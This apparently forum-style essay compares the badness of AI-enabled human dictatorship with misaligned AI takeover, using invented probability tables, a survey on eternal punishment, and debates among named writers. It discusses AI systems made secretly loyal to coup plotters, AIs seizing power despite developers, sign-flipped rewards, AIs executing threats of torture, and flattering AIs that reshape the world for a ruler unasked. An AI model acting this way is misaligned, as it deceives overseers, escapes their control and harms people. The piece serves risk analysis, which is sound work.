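The argument that ruthless people win power depends on what winning requires. Past dictators had to outmanoeuvre rivals, inspire followers and frighten everyone else for years. Someone who seized power with AI might need good technical understanding and the right job, but much less appetite for dominating people. It is then unclear whether he would have worse values than the average person.

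Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Most people who want to rule the world hold none of these positions. Forethought also suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only if they had a clear opportunity. The main danger would then be ordinary ambitious people tempted by circumstances.

Ideology would matter less as well. Davidson pointed out that people who try to grab power today need supporters, so they can't be too brazen and must offer plausible justifications. Plotters would not have to persuade AI systems. He estimated that they could succeed with about 10% of a country's military systems secretly loyal to them, provided that the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A cynic could therefore take power without followers willing to die for him, who are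 a fanatic's greatest asset.

Easier coups would also weaken the selection for cruelty. If only the worst 5% of people with access would try to seize power, every would-be ruler would be one of the worst. If 40% would try, the worst 5% could be at most an eighth of them. Autocracy would become more likely because more people would attempt coups, but the average autocrat would be less extreme. The worst regimes could therefore make up a smaller share of autocracies and still be more likely overall.

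I still expect some selection for ruthlessness. A company leader might gather influence gradually, for reasons that seem harmless to him. But at some point he would have to do something outrageous, such as secretly making the company's AI loyal to him, and many people in his position would refuse.

 

The weights therefore depend on the route to power, and one way to estimate them is route by route. The figures below are invented.

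| Route to lasting control | Share of autocratic victories | Chance that the winner is the worst kind | Contribution to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing autocracy makes its rule permanent | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| An elected leader seizes power | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| The head of an AI company seizes power | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| A revolutionary movement takes over | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| All routes | 100% | | 8% |

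Revolutionary movements account for one in twenty victories but a quarter of the weight. The first route gets the largest share because Davidson thought China and Russia were at very high risk of an executive coup, in which a head of state uses his office to remove the remaining limits on his power. Rulers there have already completed at least half of the steps. They rose through existing institutions, so a coup with AI would do little to determine who rules. The character of the present system is therefore better evidence about them than that of past coup leaders.

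### Clare's estimate of permanent totalitarianism

In his first published estimate, Clare multiplied three guesses. He gave a 10% chance that someone eventually invents an AI system that gives whoever controls it a decisive edge over rivals. He gave a 3% chance that a totalitarian state invents it first, or that the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state makes its rule perpetual. The product is 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000. Several readers thought this far too low.

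A regime probably needs a decisive edge at the outset to rule the whole world, but not to survive within its own borders. North Korea has an economy of about $30 billion and has kept much stronger countries out, partly by threatening enormous damage. 80,000 Hours itself describes a case in which a totalitarian government buys, copies or steals the technology after someone else has invented it. So 10% may be reasonable for world domination but looks low for permanent control of one country.

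The same reader asked whether the regime could begin as a democracy or even a company. Clare's 3% allowed for states that become totalitarian, but the risk from those states alone could be about 3%. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup would require a couple of uncertain steps, each with perhaps a 40% chance, then wondered whether his estimate should be higher because either a company or a president could do it. If three in ten of the resulting dictators built totalitarian states, the United States alone would account for 3%. Three in ten is a high share, since most autocracies never became totalitarian, but the calculation leaves out every other country.

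The 1% estimate is the hardest to defend. 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist any attempt at permanent rule, but the estimate applies only after a totalitarian state has gained a decisive edge, when foreign resistance should matter much less. The remaining obstacles are internal, such as rebellion, technical failure and a change of heart among the rulers. These could well stop a regime from lasting literally forever, but an estimate of 1% implies that they almost always would.

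In *David Althaus's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Althaus also doubted that other countries would resist. He wrote that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela seem to do now. He estimated that autocracies produce 20–25% of the world's output, so a naive extrapolation would give them about that share of the future. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control most of the future, but he thought there was perhaps more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical one would permanently control a significant part of it and cause astronomical suffering. He said he hadn't thought much about the number.

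80,000 Hours has since replaced the estimate. It now estimates a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible within roughly a century, a 25% chance that a leader or group then tries to establish it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is about 0.3%, or 1 in 330, roughly a hundred times the first figure. The second step counts any leader or group that tries, totalitarian or not, so the result may be too high for totalitarianism alone.

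A regime weight is one kind of regime's share of the total chance that an autocracy gains lasting control, and neither figure measures it. Even a hundredfold increase in the overall risk need not change the weight. Suppose that, if the technology exists, the worst kind of regime has a 0.4% chance of gaining lasting control with it, and all other autocracies together have a 6% chance. The worst kind then has a weight of 0.4 ÷ 6.4, or about 6%, whether the technology has a 10% or a 25% chance of existing. Critics who raise the chance of success for totalitarian states should usually raise it for milder autocracies too. The weight changes only if the worst regimes are unusually good or bad at reaching the frontier or making their rule permanent.

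### Change before lock-in

The winner can still change until lock-in, so the earlier sum for ten changes of leader also applies to the years after victory. If a mild regime has a chance h each year of becoming one of the worst, the chance that it has done so within T years is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

At 0.5% a year, the cumulative risk is about 5% if values lock in after 10 years, 22% after 50 years and 63% after 200. The 0.5% rate is hypothetical, and a real rate would vary from year to year. It would probably be highest during a succession or a crisis, and both could be common in the years just after an AI-enabled seizure of power.

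These figures rest on the assumption that a regime that turns cruel stays cruel, but past regimes often did not. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), even the most successful totalitarian regimes rarely survive more than a few decades. Some fell to foreign armies, a threat that a regime with no rivals would not face. But the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao became less murderous without being conquered. North Korea, however, has passed from father to son to grandson with little sign of becoming milder.

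If a cruel regime has a chance m of mellowing each year, then a regime that starts out mild has this chance of being cruel after T years:

h/(h + m) × [1 − (1 − h − m)ᵀ]

The table keeps h at 0.5%. A 2% yearly chance of mellowing means that cruel periods last 50 years on average, and a 5% chance means 20 years.

| Years until lock-in | Cruel regimes never mellow | 2% chance of mellowing a year | 5% chance of mellowing a year |
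|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 19.9% | 9.1% |

Whether cruel regimes can mellow matters little if lock-in comes quickly, because few regimes will have had time to turn cruel and recover, but it matters a lot if lock-in takes 200 years. With the typical regime at +30 and the worst at −100, the expected value of lock-in after 10 years is about +24 whether or not cruel regimes can mellow. After 200 years, it is about −52 if they never mellow and about +4 if they have a 2% chance of mellowing each year.

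A long delay before lock-in raises the risk of a cruel regime if the winner starts out mild, and lowers it if the winner starts out cruel. Suppose a mild regime has a 0.5% chance of turning cruel each year (h), and a cruel one has a 2% chance of turning mild (m). A regime that is cruel when it wins then has a 43% chance of being cruel after 50 years and a 20% chance after 200. Whichever kind wins, the chance of cruelty approaches h/(h + m), which is 20% here. Waiting therefore raises the chance of a cruel regime if that chance is below 20% at the moment of victory, and lowers it if it is above 20%.

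AI would probably change both rates. A dictator who used it to avoid the succession problem would have no heir to soften or worsen his rule. A ruler could also use AI to learn more about the harm he was doing, but only if he wanted to know. Mellowing could even end the autocracy, as it did when the Soviet Union collapsed after Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, and a regime that becomes a democracy is no longer part of the calculation.

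The worst regimes may also lock in their values sooner, since milder rulers have less reason to bind their successors forever. Althaus argues that fanatical ideologies forbid criticism and treat doubters as evil, so their followers would resist any process meant to improve their values. Some malevolent people likewise see empathy as a weakness and don't want to change.

Suppose a regime starts out mild, mild regimes turn cruel at a rate of 0.5% a year, and cruel ones turn mild at 2%. If both kinds lock in their values at a rate of 1% a year, the regime has about a 14% chance of ending up permanently cruel. If cruel regimes instead lock in at 10% a year while mild ones stay at 1%, the chance is about 29%. A cruel period that would once have lasted a few decades could then become permanent.

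## How much suffering the worst regimes could cause

Two permanently cruel regimes could differ enormously in how much harm they did, because one ruler might want his opponents poor and silent while another might want them in agony forever. The values of −100 and −600 used so far for the worst regime are invented. Whether a real regime could be that bad depends on why a ruler with obedient AI might cause extreme suffering and how much of it he would want.

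Harm is agential when someone wants others to suffer, and incidental when the suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal. Sadism and punishment lead to agential harm, and exploitation usually leads to incidental harm. Threats are harder to classify, because a person who makes one usually hopes never to carry it out.

### Rulers who enjoy cruelty

Some of history's worst rulers seem to have enjoyed other people's pain. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) collects accounts of three of them. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture and in imitating the victims. After officers tried to kill Hitler in 1944, he had the plotters hanged with piano wire, which may have deterred others. He also had their deaths filmed, and his armaments minister, Albert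 Speer, recalled him watching the film repeatedly, which had no deterrent effect.

Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they clearly have high levels of at least some of four traits, which are narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism (pleasure in hurting others). These traits vary in degree. Many people enjoy a minor mishap befalling a politician they dislike, but few would enjoy watching torture. Someone with one of the traits is more likely to have the others, so a struggle for power that rewards manipulation would probably favour sadists somewhat, even if sadism itself doesn't help them win.

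In the past, sadistic rulers needed torturers and guards, and their victims eventually died. Obedient AI could do the torturers' work. Advanced medicine, or mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer), might let a ruler keep both his victims and himself alive indefinitely. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with such technology and point out that nobody would be left to restrain them.

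They acknowledge that little of this is established. Historians may look harder for bad traits in leaders who did great harm, and overlook the same traits in leaders who did good. Political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than personality does. The most dangerous people are also the hardest to study, because most research on psychopaths uses prisoners, and a malevolent person with good self-control is unlikely to end up in prison or in a therapist's office. They also mention autocrats who used great power fairly well, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev. These cases suggest that character matters, but they don't show how often a sadist would win power.

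### Punishment as a moral duty

A ruler could also cause extreme suffering because he thinks it is right. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that their suffering is good even if it deters nobody. Most people are retributivists to some extent, but they want to punish only a few serious wrongdoers, and not forever. The essay on ideological fanaticism argues that fanatics may regard everyone who disagrees with them as evil, and no punishment as too severe. In the Nazi camps, the Soviet Gulag and Tuol Sleng, a Khmer Rouge prison, guards used torture to extract confessions and spread fear, but their cruelty often seemed to go well beyond what those purposes required.

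A religious fanatic with advanced technology might even try to build hell. This would be a very strange reading of Christianity or Islam, both of which reserve that judgement for God, and the essay reports no serious theologian who has proposed it. Many believers also think that God's mercy will save everyone, or that the unsaved will cease to exist. But some fanatics have tried to make prophecies come true, and a sadist could use scripture as an excuse. If a ruler expected to see the damned suffering, an AI that was too eager to please might arrange it without being asked, instead of telling him that his beliefs were false.

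Nonreligious people can also wish for endless punishment. Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist known for his compassionate view of human behaviour, opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy about torturing Hitler for as long as possible, though he insists he would never want to act on it. A secular regime could direct the same impulse at traitors or counterrevolutionaries.

Members of fanatical movements can also compete to prove their loyalty through ever more extreme measures, as people did during Mao's Cultural Revolution. In such a movement, anyone who suggested merely executing an enemy could look weak. Members might also keep widening the definition of an enemy so that they never ran out of people to punish.

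### A survey about eternal punishment

For the same essay, researchers asked 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about extreme, everlasting punishment. They kept 1,084 of the responses, about a third. To be included, people had to pass two attention checks, say they had answered honestly, give a valid age and answer roughly consistently. For example, the researchers excluded anyone who said that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve unbearable pain forever.

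The main questions included one about creating hell, one about wanting a system of such punishment, and one about whether the respondent would create that system. The researchers called a response "consistent and concerning" if the person agreed with the statement and, on two separate questions, chose "forever" as the length of the punishment and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

| "Consistent and concerning" responses | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
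|---|---|---|
| Create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Want such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the included respondents said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7% or more, which today would be more than half a billion people. Those who wanted hell to be created tended to score higher on a measure of sadism (correlation 0.25) and on several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, so many people who gave such answers were neither sadists nor fanatics.

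The researchers warn against reading too much into the results. People answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably, and rushed paid respondents may treat a question about hell as a question about whether they disapprove of evil. Many gave inconsistent answers. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the question about hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% also said that at least 1% of people deserved it. Just 13% of Pakistani respondents met the criteria for inclusion, the lowest rate of any country. Meanings may also have shifted in translation, and online samples are not representative. In one American sample, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in another that was closer to the national figure.

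A reader of the essay noticed that, in one table, a quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. That table included almost everyone, however carelessly they had answered. Among Chinese respondents who met the criteria, a quarter said at least 10%. The reader still suspected that the Chinese data were noisier than the American and British data. The researcher who analysed the survey replied that people who answered at random would rarely count as "consistent and concerning", and that the share of respondents who did was about the same without attention checks.

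Her first point holds up fairly well. Someone answering at random would agree with the statement about three times in seven and choose "forever" from the possible durations one time in 11, so about 4% of random responses would qualify. Even if a third of a country's respondents had answered at random, they would have added little more than one percentage point to its result. The survey can't rule out that some people carelessly chose the most extreme answer each time.

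It is much less clear what the results imply about rulers. Most people who say they would create an eternal prison would presumably recoil if they had to run one. The essay responds that powerful AI could make giving such an order as quick and abstract as answering a survey, so a ruler might never have to face what he had ordered. But unlike a survey respondent, he could also find out what his order had done and change it years later. The survey is evidence that wanting such a prison is not rare, but only weak evidence about how many people would keep wanting it.

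### Threats

A ruler might also carry out a threat to cause suffering, even if he would prefer not to, so that people believe his next threat. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to be less reluctant than others to make threats. Their evidence is indirect, and comes from settings very different from conflicts between states armed with advanced AI. One study found that antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common in a group of criminals, many of them convicted of robbery or extortion, as in a comparison group. Another linked narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism to aggressive tactics at work, including threats of punishment.

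Threats are especially dangerous because the person making them chooses whatever the victim would hate most. A regime that wanted concessions from compassionate people could threaten to create enormous numbers of suffering minds, even if it took no pleasure in their suffering. It could order its AI to carry out the threat automatically unless the other side gave way. The essay on fanaticism also mentions the philosopher William MacAskill's worry that parties to a future bargain might deliberately change their own preferences to value suffering in order to strengthen their position.

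This danger requires someone outside the regime to threaten. A single world government would have no foreign rivals, so the danger is greatest if several powers with advanced AI each secure their own territory permanently. The essay considers this outcome plausible and argues that fanatics who controlled even 1% of the reachable universe might cause astronomical suffering. Dividing the world among several powers would therefore give each ruler outsiders to threaten, even though it would limit what he could do to his own subjects.

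### Suffering as a by-product

A regime could cause suffering on a huge scale without any cruel intent if digital minds (minds that run on computers, including some AI systems) can suffer. Nobody knows whether they can. A reader of Althaus's *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* suggested that the most effective way to make AI obedient might be to treat it terribly, for example by causing it pain. If so, every obedient AI worker in a regime's economy might have suffered to become obedient.

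Factory farming is the closest precedent. The essay on fanaticism estimates that it kills hundreds of billions of animals each year. People who eat the meat don't want the animals to suffer, but they want cheap meat. Democracies have allowed factory farming too, so obedient AI under democratic control might also lead to the mistreatment of digital minds. An autocracy would be more dangerous mainly because it could silence anyone who objected.

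Fanatical regimes might also have fewer scruples. Nazi doctors and the Japanese army's Unit 731 carried out experiments in which extreme suffering and death were inevitable. Such experiments have never given a country a large advantage, but mistreating digital minds might be profitable.

Althaus thought that incidental suffering would be easier to bargain away. People who care about suffering could offer a selfish ruler something in return for using slightly less efficient methods that caused much less pain. A sadist or a retributivist would be much harder to bargain with, because the suffering is part of what he wants. But people may have nothing left to offer a ruler who already owns everything, and he would then reduce the suffering only if he cared about it at least a little himself.

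### The case that secure power makes rulers kinder

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, argued in 2026 that most rulers with obedient AI would care enough about people to treat them well. He thought dictators have caused suffering mainly through incompetence, ignorance and greed, and that superhuman AI would remove those causes, so that a ruler's treatment of people would depend only on what he wanted. A ruler could make everyone rich just by asking the AI to do it, and Herd pointed out that most people give strangers something, even if only a little.

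He offered Russian serfdom as an example. Landowners mistreated their serfs mostly for money, some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin, and outright sadism seemed rare. This is thin evidence, since Herd said everything he knew about the period came from asking AI models. He also claimed that famines caused by mismanagement had killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice had. That is hard to reconcile with Rummel's figures for communist China, in which the famine of 1958 to 1962 accounts for only about half of the deaths. Herd acknowledged that the ratio depends on how people classify deaths that a ruler foresaw and accepted.

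Herd's more original claim is that secure power would improve people. Past rulers feared being overthrown, and some expected their enemies to torture or kill them and their families. Herd thinks that fear and competition made them worse, which would explain why power seems to corrupt. In his view, a ruler with an honest adviser, centuries to reflect and no rivals would gradually come to act on the goodwill that most people have. The ruler might demand a few festivals in his honour and keep vast resources for his own projects. But he would probably end up wanting freedom and well-being for everyone else, since most people would rather be remembered as heroes than as villains.

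Herd put the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome under such a ruler at 90–99%, but said that "the risks are in the tails and not the average." He gave a 1–10% chance that the person who gained control would be truly horrible, and said that no amount of safety or information would make such a person better. He thought that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that they are overrepresented among the powerful.

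Even the optimists in this argument place the danger in the rare extreme cases. Herd also stressed that he had spent limited time on the question and had found almost no other close analysis of it. He would rather nobody built obedient superhuman AI, but he argued that giving everyone AI capable of taking over the world would be even more dangerous than having a single ruler.

### Replies to Herd

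Herd developed the argument in a debate with cousin_it, another LessWrong writer. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revising them about ten times in response to each other, and still disagreed when they published the final versions.

According to cousin_it, how badly rulers treat people depends mostly on how much more powerful the rulers are. Leopold II was good to the Belgians while he was horrible to the Congolese. Herd explains this by saying that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with AI would have no reason to extract by force. cousin_it replied that the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans either, and treated them terribly. Herd answered that it wanted their land. Neither case can settle how a ruler who already had everything he wanted would treat people, because no past ruler was in that position.

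cousin_it had another reply that doesn't depend on greed. A ruler rich enough to look after his favourite creatures might decide that human beings are not his favourites. He could create new ones that suited him better, and the people he discarded would have no way to object. He might also impose an ideology on everyone because he thought it was good for them.

They also disagreed about the quality of the advice. cousin_it thought that rulers want AI that always agrees with them, citing the American government's demand that Anthropic place no restrictions on how it used the company's AI. Flattery could make the ruler more self-important, until other people seemed less real to him. Herd answered that a highly capable AI would flatter its ruler only if he asked it to, and that he would remember having asked.

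That answer works better for a vain ruler than for a fanatical one, who would never have to ask for flattery because he would regard it as the truth. The essay on fanaticism imagines a theocrat who gains control of superhuman AI in 2040, after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. An honest adviser would have to tell him that his life's work had been a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared only about his wishes might conclude that he would rather not know, and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

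Readers of the debate questioned whether comfort makes anyone better. One argued that people usually grow morally because of hardship and unpleasant surprises, and compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for. There might be a small chance each day that the ruler would ask his AI to help him become wiser, but he might first ask for some other change to his mind that would stop him from ever wanting wisdom. Herd replied that the ruler wouldn't have to improve, because if he wished people well even slightly more than he wished them ill, he could tell his AI to make their lives better.

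Another reader noted that many people today are physically safe but still worry constantly about what others think of them. A dictator with the same worry might control his subjects' opinions to make sure they admired him. Herd agreed this was a concern, but thought the simplest way to win people's approval would be to give them good lives.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more sceptical than Herd. In an interview quoted in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he said he saw no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after becoming rich or powerful. Psychological research gives this view some support for the worst rulers. Althaus and Baumann report that malevolent traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic, and have no established treatment. There is no comparable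 evidence either way for people of ordinary character.

Althaus has also pointed out that as scarcity recedes, people will disagree less about practical matters such as jobs and prices and more about what they ultimately value, which may leave no room for compromise with fanatics. Herd would probably agree that a ruler's values would matter more in a world of plenty. He expects this to be good in most cases, while Althaus is worried about the cases where it isn't.

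Herd and cousin_it therefore disagree most about the ordinary ruler. If cousin_it is right that even an average overlord would neglect or replace his subjects, the value of +30 for a typical autocracy is too high. If Herd is right, +30 is too low, and the value might be closer to +80. By the break-even formula, a 10% chance of a horrible ruler would then make autocracy worse than an empty future only if his rule were worse than −720. With a 1% chance, his rule would have to be worse than −7,920.

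### How bad the worst could be compared with the best

Whether a future can be anywhere near that bad depends on how the worst suffering compares with the greatest happiness. Let r be the amount of the greatest happiness needed to make up for one unit of the worst suffering, when each unit takes the same resources to produce. Suppose that a regime would otherwise be worth +30, but that it devotes a share f of the world's resources to making people suffer as much as possible. Its value is then

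V = 30(1 − f) − 100rf

The table gives the result for some invented values of r and f.

| Share of resources spent on suffering (f) | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +29 | +20 | −70 |
| 10% | +17 | −73 | −973 |
| 100% | −100 | −1,000 | −10,000 |

On the symmetric view, r is 1, and no future can be worse than −100. The main argument for this view is that pleasure and pain are both states of a mind, and there seems to be no physical reason why one would take more resources to produce than the other. Evolution may explain why most people find the worst pain much more intense than the greatest pleasure, since an injury can end an animal's chance of having offspring, while a good meal improves it only slightly. Engineers who could design minds would not have to keep this imbalance.

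Other people would set r much higher. Some think that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. They might point out that many people would refuse to endure a day of the worst torture in return for ten or even a hundred days of the greatest happiness. A defender of the symmetric view could answer that nobody has experienced happiness as intense as the worst torture, so people can't know what they would be turning down.

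A few go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. For them, r is infinite, and any regime that tortured even one person badly enough would be worse than an empty world. On this view, the comparison with misaligned AI depends only on which outcome is likely to contain more of the worst suffering.

Giving suffering extra weight also changes the value of an ordinary autocracy. Its +30 might consist of 40 points of happiness minus 10 points of suffering. Counting suffering three times as heavily would lower the total to +10, and counting it four times as heavily would lower it to 0. Applying the extra weight only to the worst regime would be inconsistent.

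Resources also limit how much suffering a regime could cause. Suppose that the best future would contain 8 trillion people at any one time, about a thousand times as many as today. Torturing everyone now alive for as long as that future lasted would take roughly 0.1% of its resources. Even with r at 100, this would lower a typical autocracy only from +30 to about +20, which seems far too small a drop for torturing 8 billion people for that long. Some will conclude that adding up value in this way is a mistake, others that our intuitions are unreliable about such large numbers.

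In a world no bigger than today's, the same kind of cruelty would count for much more. If a ruler condemned 7% of the population and the victims' suffering took up 7% of resources, the future would be worth about +21 with r at 1 and about −42 with r at 10. A quarter of the survey's respondents reached or exceeded 7% for the share of the population condemned.

The worst outcomes require a ruler who wants to create new victims on a vast scale, or at least doesn't mind doing so. Most motives give a ruler no reason to go that far. A conqueror who wants only land and glory has no reason to keep the conquered in pain. A sadist can watch only so much suffering, and the essay on fanaticism describes most malevolent people as self-centred and opportunistic, so they might be satisfied with a tiny share of the universe. A regime that exploited digital minds could cause suffering throughout its economy,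 but would have no reason to make it as intense as possible. Only a threat or a belief in boundless punishment gives a ruler a reason to increase both the number of victims and their pain.

Even a believer in boundless punishment would probably want other things too, such as a paradise for his followers, and these would compete for the same resources. A tenth of the world's resources would be a lot to spend on punishment, but North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its national income on its armed forces and nuclear programme, even though many of its people are malnourished. It does so at least partly out of fear of its enemies. A regime with no enemies left would spend that much on making people suffer only if it considered their suffering a main purpose of its rule.

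## The worst outcomes of a misaligned AI takeover

The calculations so far have mostly valued an AI takeover at 0, as if it always left an empty future, while autocracies ranged from comfortable to horrific. This is unfair to autocracies, because a comparison that considers their full range of outcomes should do the same for AI takeovers. Some takeovers might leave a fairly good future, and a few might be as bad as the worst regimes.

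### Whether people would survive

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that if misaligned AI took effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die, and there would be a 25% chance of literal extinction.

The largest danger in that estimate is industrial growth. AIs that wanted energy and materials might build so much that they boiled the oceans, and if they cared nothing for people, everyone would die as a by-product. Sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control, so even a faint preference for keeping people alive could be enough. Redwood Research thinks such a preference is about 85% likely. Training might leave the AIs with some concern for people, or others, such as aliens the AIs met later, might reward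 them for sparing people. The preference could still fail to save anyone, for instance if several AIs were racing one another and none could risk the delay. The overall estimate is a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity and a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

The takeover itself adds about 5 percentage points to the estimated chance of extinction, because killing people might make it easier for the AIs to win or to keep power. AIs that actively wanted people dead add about 4 more. One reader of the notes thought these numbers were far too hopeful and gave only a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care about people even a little. The reader argued that developers who could instil a lasting concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. By this estimate, extinction would be by far the most likely result.

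Survival wouldn't make the future good, either. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers AIs that care slightly about people's welfare and leave them a tiny share of the universe. If a future's value is proportional to the resources that go into good lives, and the best future is worth +100, then a future with a billionth of the best future's resources is worth 0.0000001, which is barely different from extinction. Someone who cares mostly about the people now alive would need a different scale, on which a takeover that killed half of them would be much worse than life under an ordinary dictator.

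The best cases are takeovers by AIs whose training partly worked. Davidson expects such systems would waste much of the future but still create a lot of value by human standards. A reader of his note pointed out that anyone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where developers narrowly succeed with worlds where they narrowly fail. AIs from a narrow failure are more likely to have kept some human values.

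### Three routes to extreme suffering

The worst takeovers would be worse than extinction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* argues that new technology has enabled massive increases in suffering on Earth, even as the average person's life plausibly improved. With space settlement, suffering could become significant compared with everything else in the long-term future. An AI takeover could lead to suffering on that scale in at least three ways.

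Conflict between AIs is one way a misaligned takeover could lead to the worst outcomes. Redwood Research considers the possibility that an AI harms people to follow through on a threat, either its own or one that somebody else pays it to carry out, and expects that the victims would probably fare worse than if they had died. Such threats work only on a target that cares about the people threatened. An AI whose only goal is to build factories would not give in to a threat to torture people, but a surviving human government or an AI with good values might. As with rival dictators, the danger is greatest when power is divided.

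Another route is a goal with the wrong sign. Developers train many AI systems using a number called the reward, which rises when the system does well. If the reward captured human values accurately but a bug flipped its sign, the system would learn to seek whatever people most want to avoid. Testers would surely notice a system that behaved atrociously from the start, so the error would have to appear late or affect only rare situations. Smaller mistakes could also be terrible, for example if an AI valued keeping people alive without caring whether they wanted to live.

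A LessWrong reader of Davidson's note guessed that an AI is about as likely to have a goal exactly opposite to human values as to have the right goal, though both are very unlikely. If happiness and suffering count equally, the two possibilities cancel out. For someone who thinks the worst suffering outweighs the greatest happiness ten to one, the bad possibility would lower the expected value ten times as much as the good one would raise it. Better alignment techniques might also raise the risk of an opposite goal before they lowered it, since a system that knows nothing about human values can't pursue their opposite.

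The third route is cruelty learned from people, since language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing that includes plenty of vengeance and sadism. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, including the belief that someone deserves to suffer. It defines spite as a motive to frustrate what others want. Insulting a chatbot you believe has no feelings could be spiteful but hardly sadistic. If developers trained AIs by making them compete, spite seems a more likely result than sadism, because beating a rival means frustrating its plans whether or not it can suffer. The post lists AI training among the ways sadistic preferences could arise, but considers it very unlikely by default that any agent would sadistically cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

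### Davidson's argument

Since both sides have a range of outcomes, the comparison depends on which humans and which AIs would seize power. Davidson's January 2025 note, updated that May, starts with two probability distributions, one for how good a random person's values are and one for how good a future AI's values are. He thinks the AI average is higher because evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it far more closely than society monitors anyone. But he is less certain about AI, so its distribution is wider. People mostly want familiar things such as love, games and friendship, while an AI might want something very strange.

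He then draws a line and supposes that only minds with values worse than the line seize power. The wider distribution suffers more from this step, because more of it lies far below the line. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with average μ and standard deviation σ, and the line is at t. The average score of those who seize power is

μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (t − μ)/σ

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve that lies below z. The scores in the table are invented. They measure only the quality of a mind's values and are separate from the value scale for futures. The line is at −10.

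| | Average | Standard deviation | Share below the line | Average of those below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 10 | 16% | −15 |
| AIs, if we knew their values as well | 10 | 10 | 2% | −14 |
| AIs, with more uncertainty | 10 | 30 | 25% | −28 |

In both rows, the average AI starts out 10 points better than the average human. With the same spread as humans, AIs are still slightly better after a takeover. With three times the spread, they are much worse, even though the average AI is the same.

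Davidson then decided that he had drawn this line in the wrong place, because whether someone seizes power depends mainly on restraint, meaning respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and less on goals. He writes, "All consequentialists want to take over!" A consequentialist judges actions only by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result, including good ones. An AI with excellent goals and no restraint might seize power to end poverty, while an AI with bizarre goals but strong restraint might let its developers shut it down. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* makes a similar distinction between an AI's attitude to the world after a takeover and its attitude to what it would have to do to get there. An AI might like the result but refuse to lie or kill for it.

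A takeover is therefore strong evidence that training in restraint failed, but only moderate evidence that training in good values failed. The strength of the second inference depends on ρ, the correlation between restraint and good values. The average values score of those who take over becomes μ − ρσ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z now marks the cutoff for restraint. If, as before, 25% of AIs and 16% of humans lack the restraint not to seize power, then with a correlation of 0.3 the uncertain AIs who take over have an average score of about −1, compared with −28 before the correction. The correlation may be higher for humans, because the people most willing to break every rule for power tend to be callous in other ways. At 0.7, the humans who take over average about −11, which is worse than the AIs. These correlations are guesses, and the disagreement about Davidson's argument is largely about how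 high they are.

He gives other reasons to prefer the AI. He doubts that it would have truly alien values, since he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AIs learn. He also expects a human ruler to be more likely to act out of sadism or revenge. He gives great weight to competence, since an AI able to take over would have to be extremely capable and so would avoid disastrous blunders, such as mishandling threats. He admits that a human who listened to AI advisers could avoid such blunders too.

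However, he warns that future training may contain much less kindness. AIs for counselling or teaching might get a lot of it, and AIs for logistics or engineering very little. As one remedy, he suggests training an AI programmer in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes judging how it treats them as well as whether its code works.

Davidson leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he calls his note rough and its methods uncertain. However, on AXRP he ranked AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance. He thought additional work on coups would be more valuable only because so few people were doing any.

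### Objections on LessWrong

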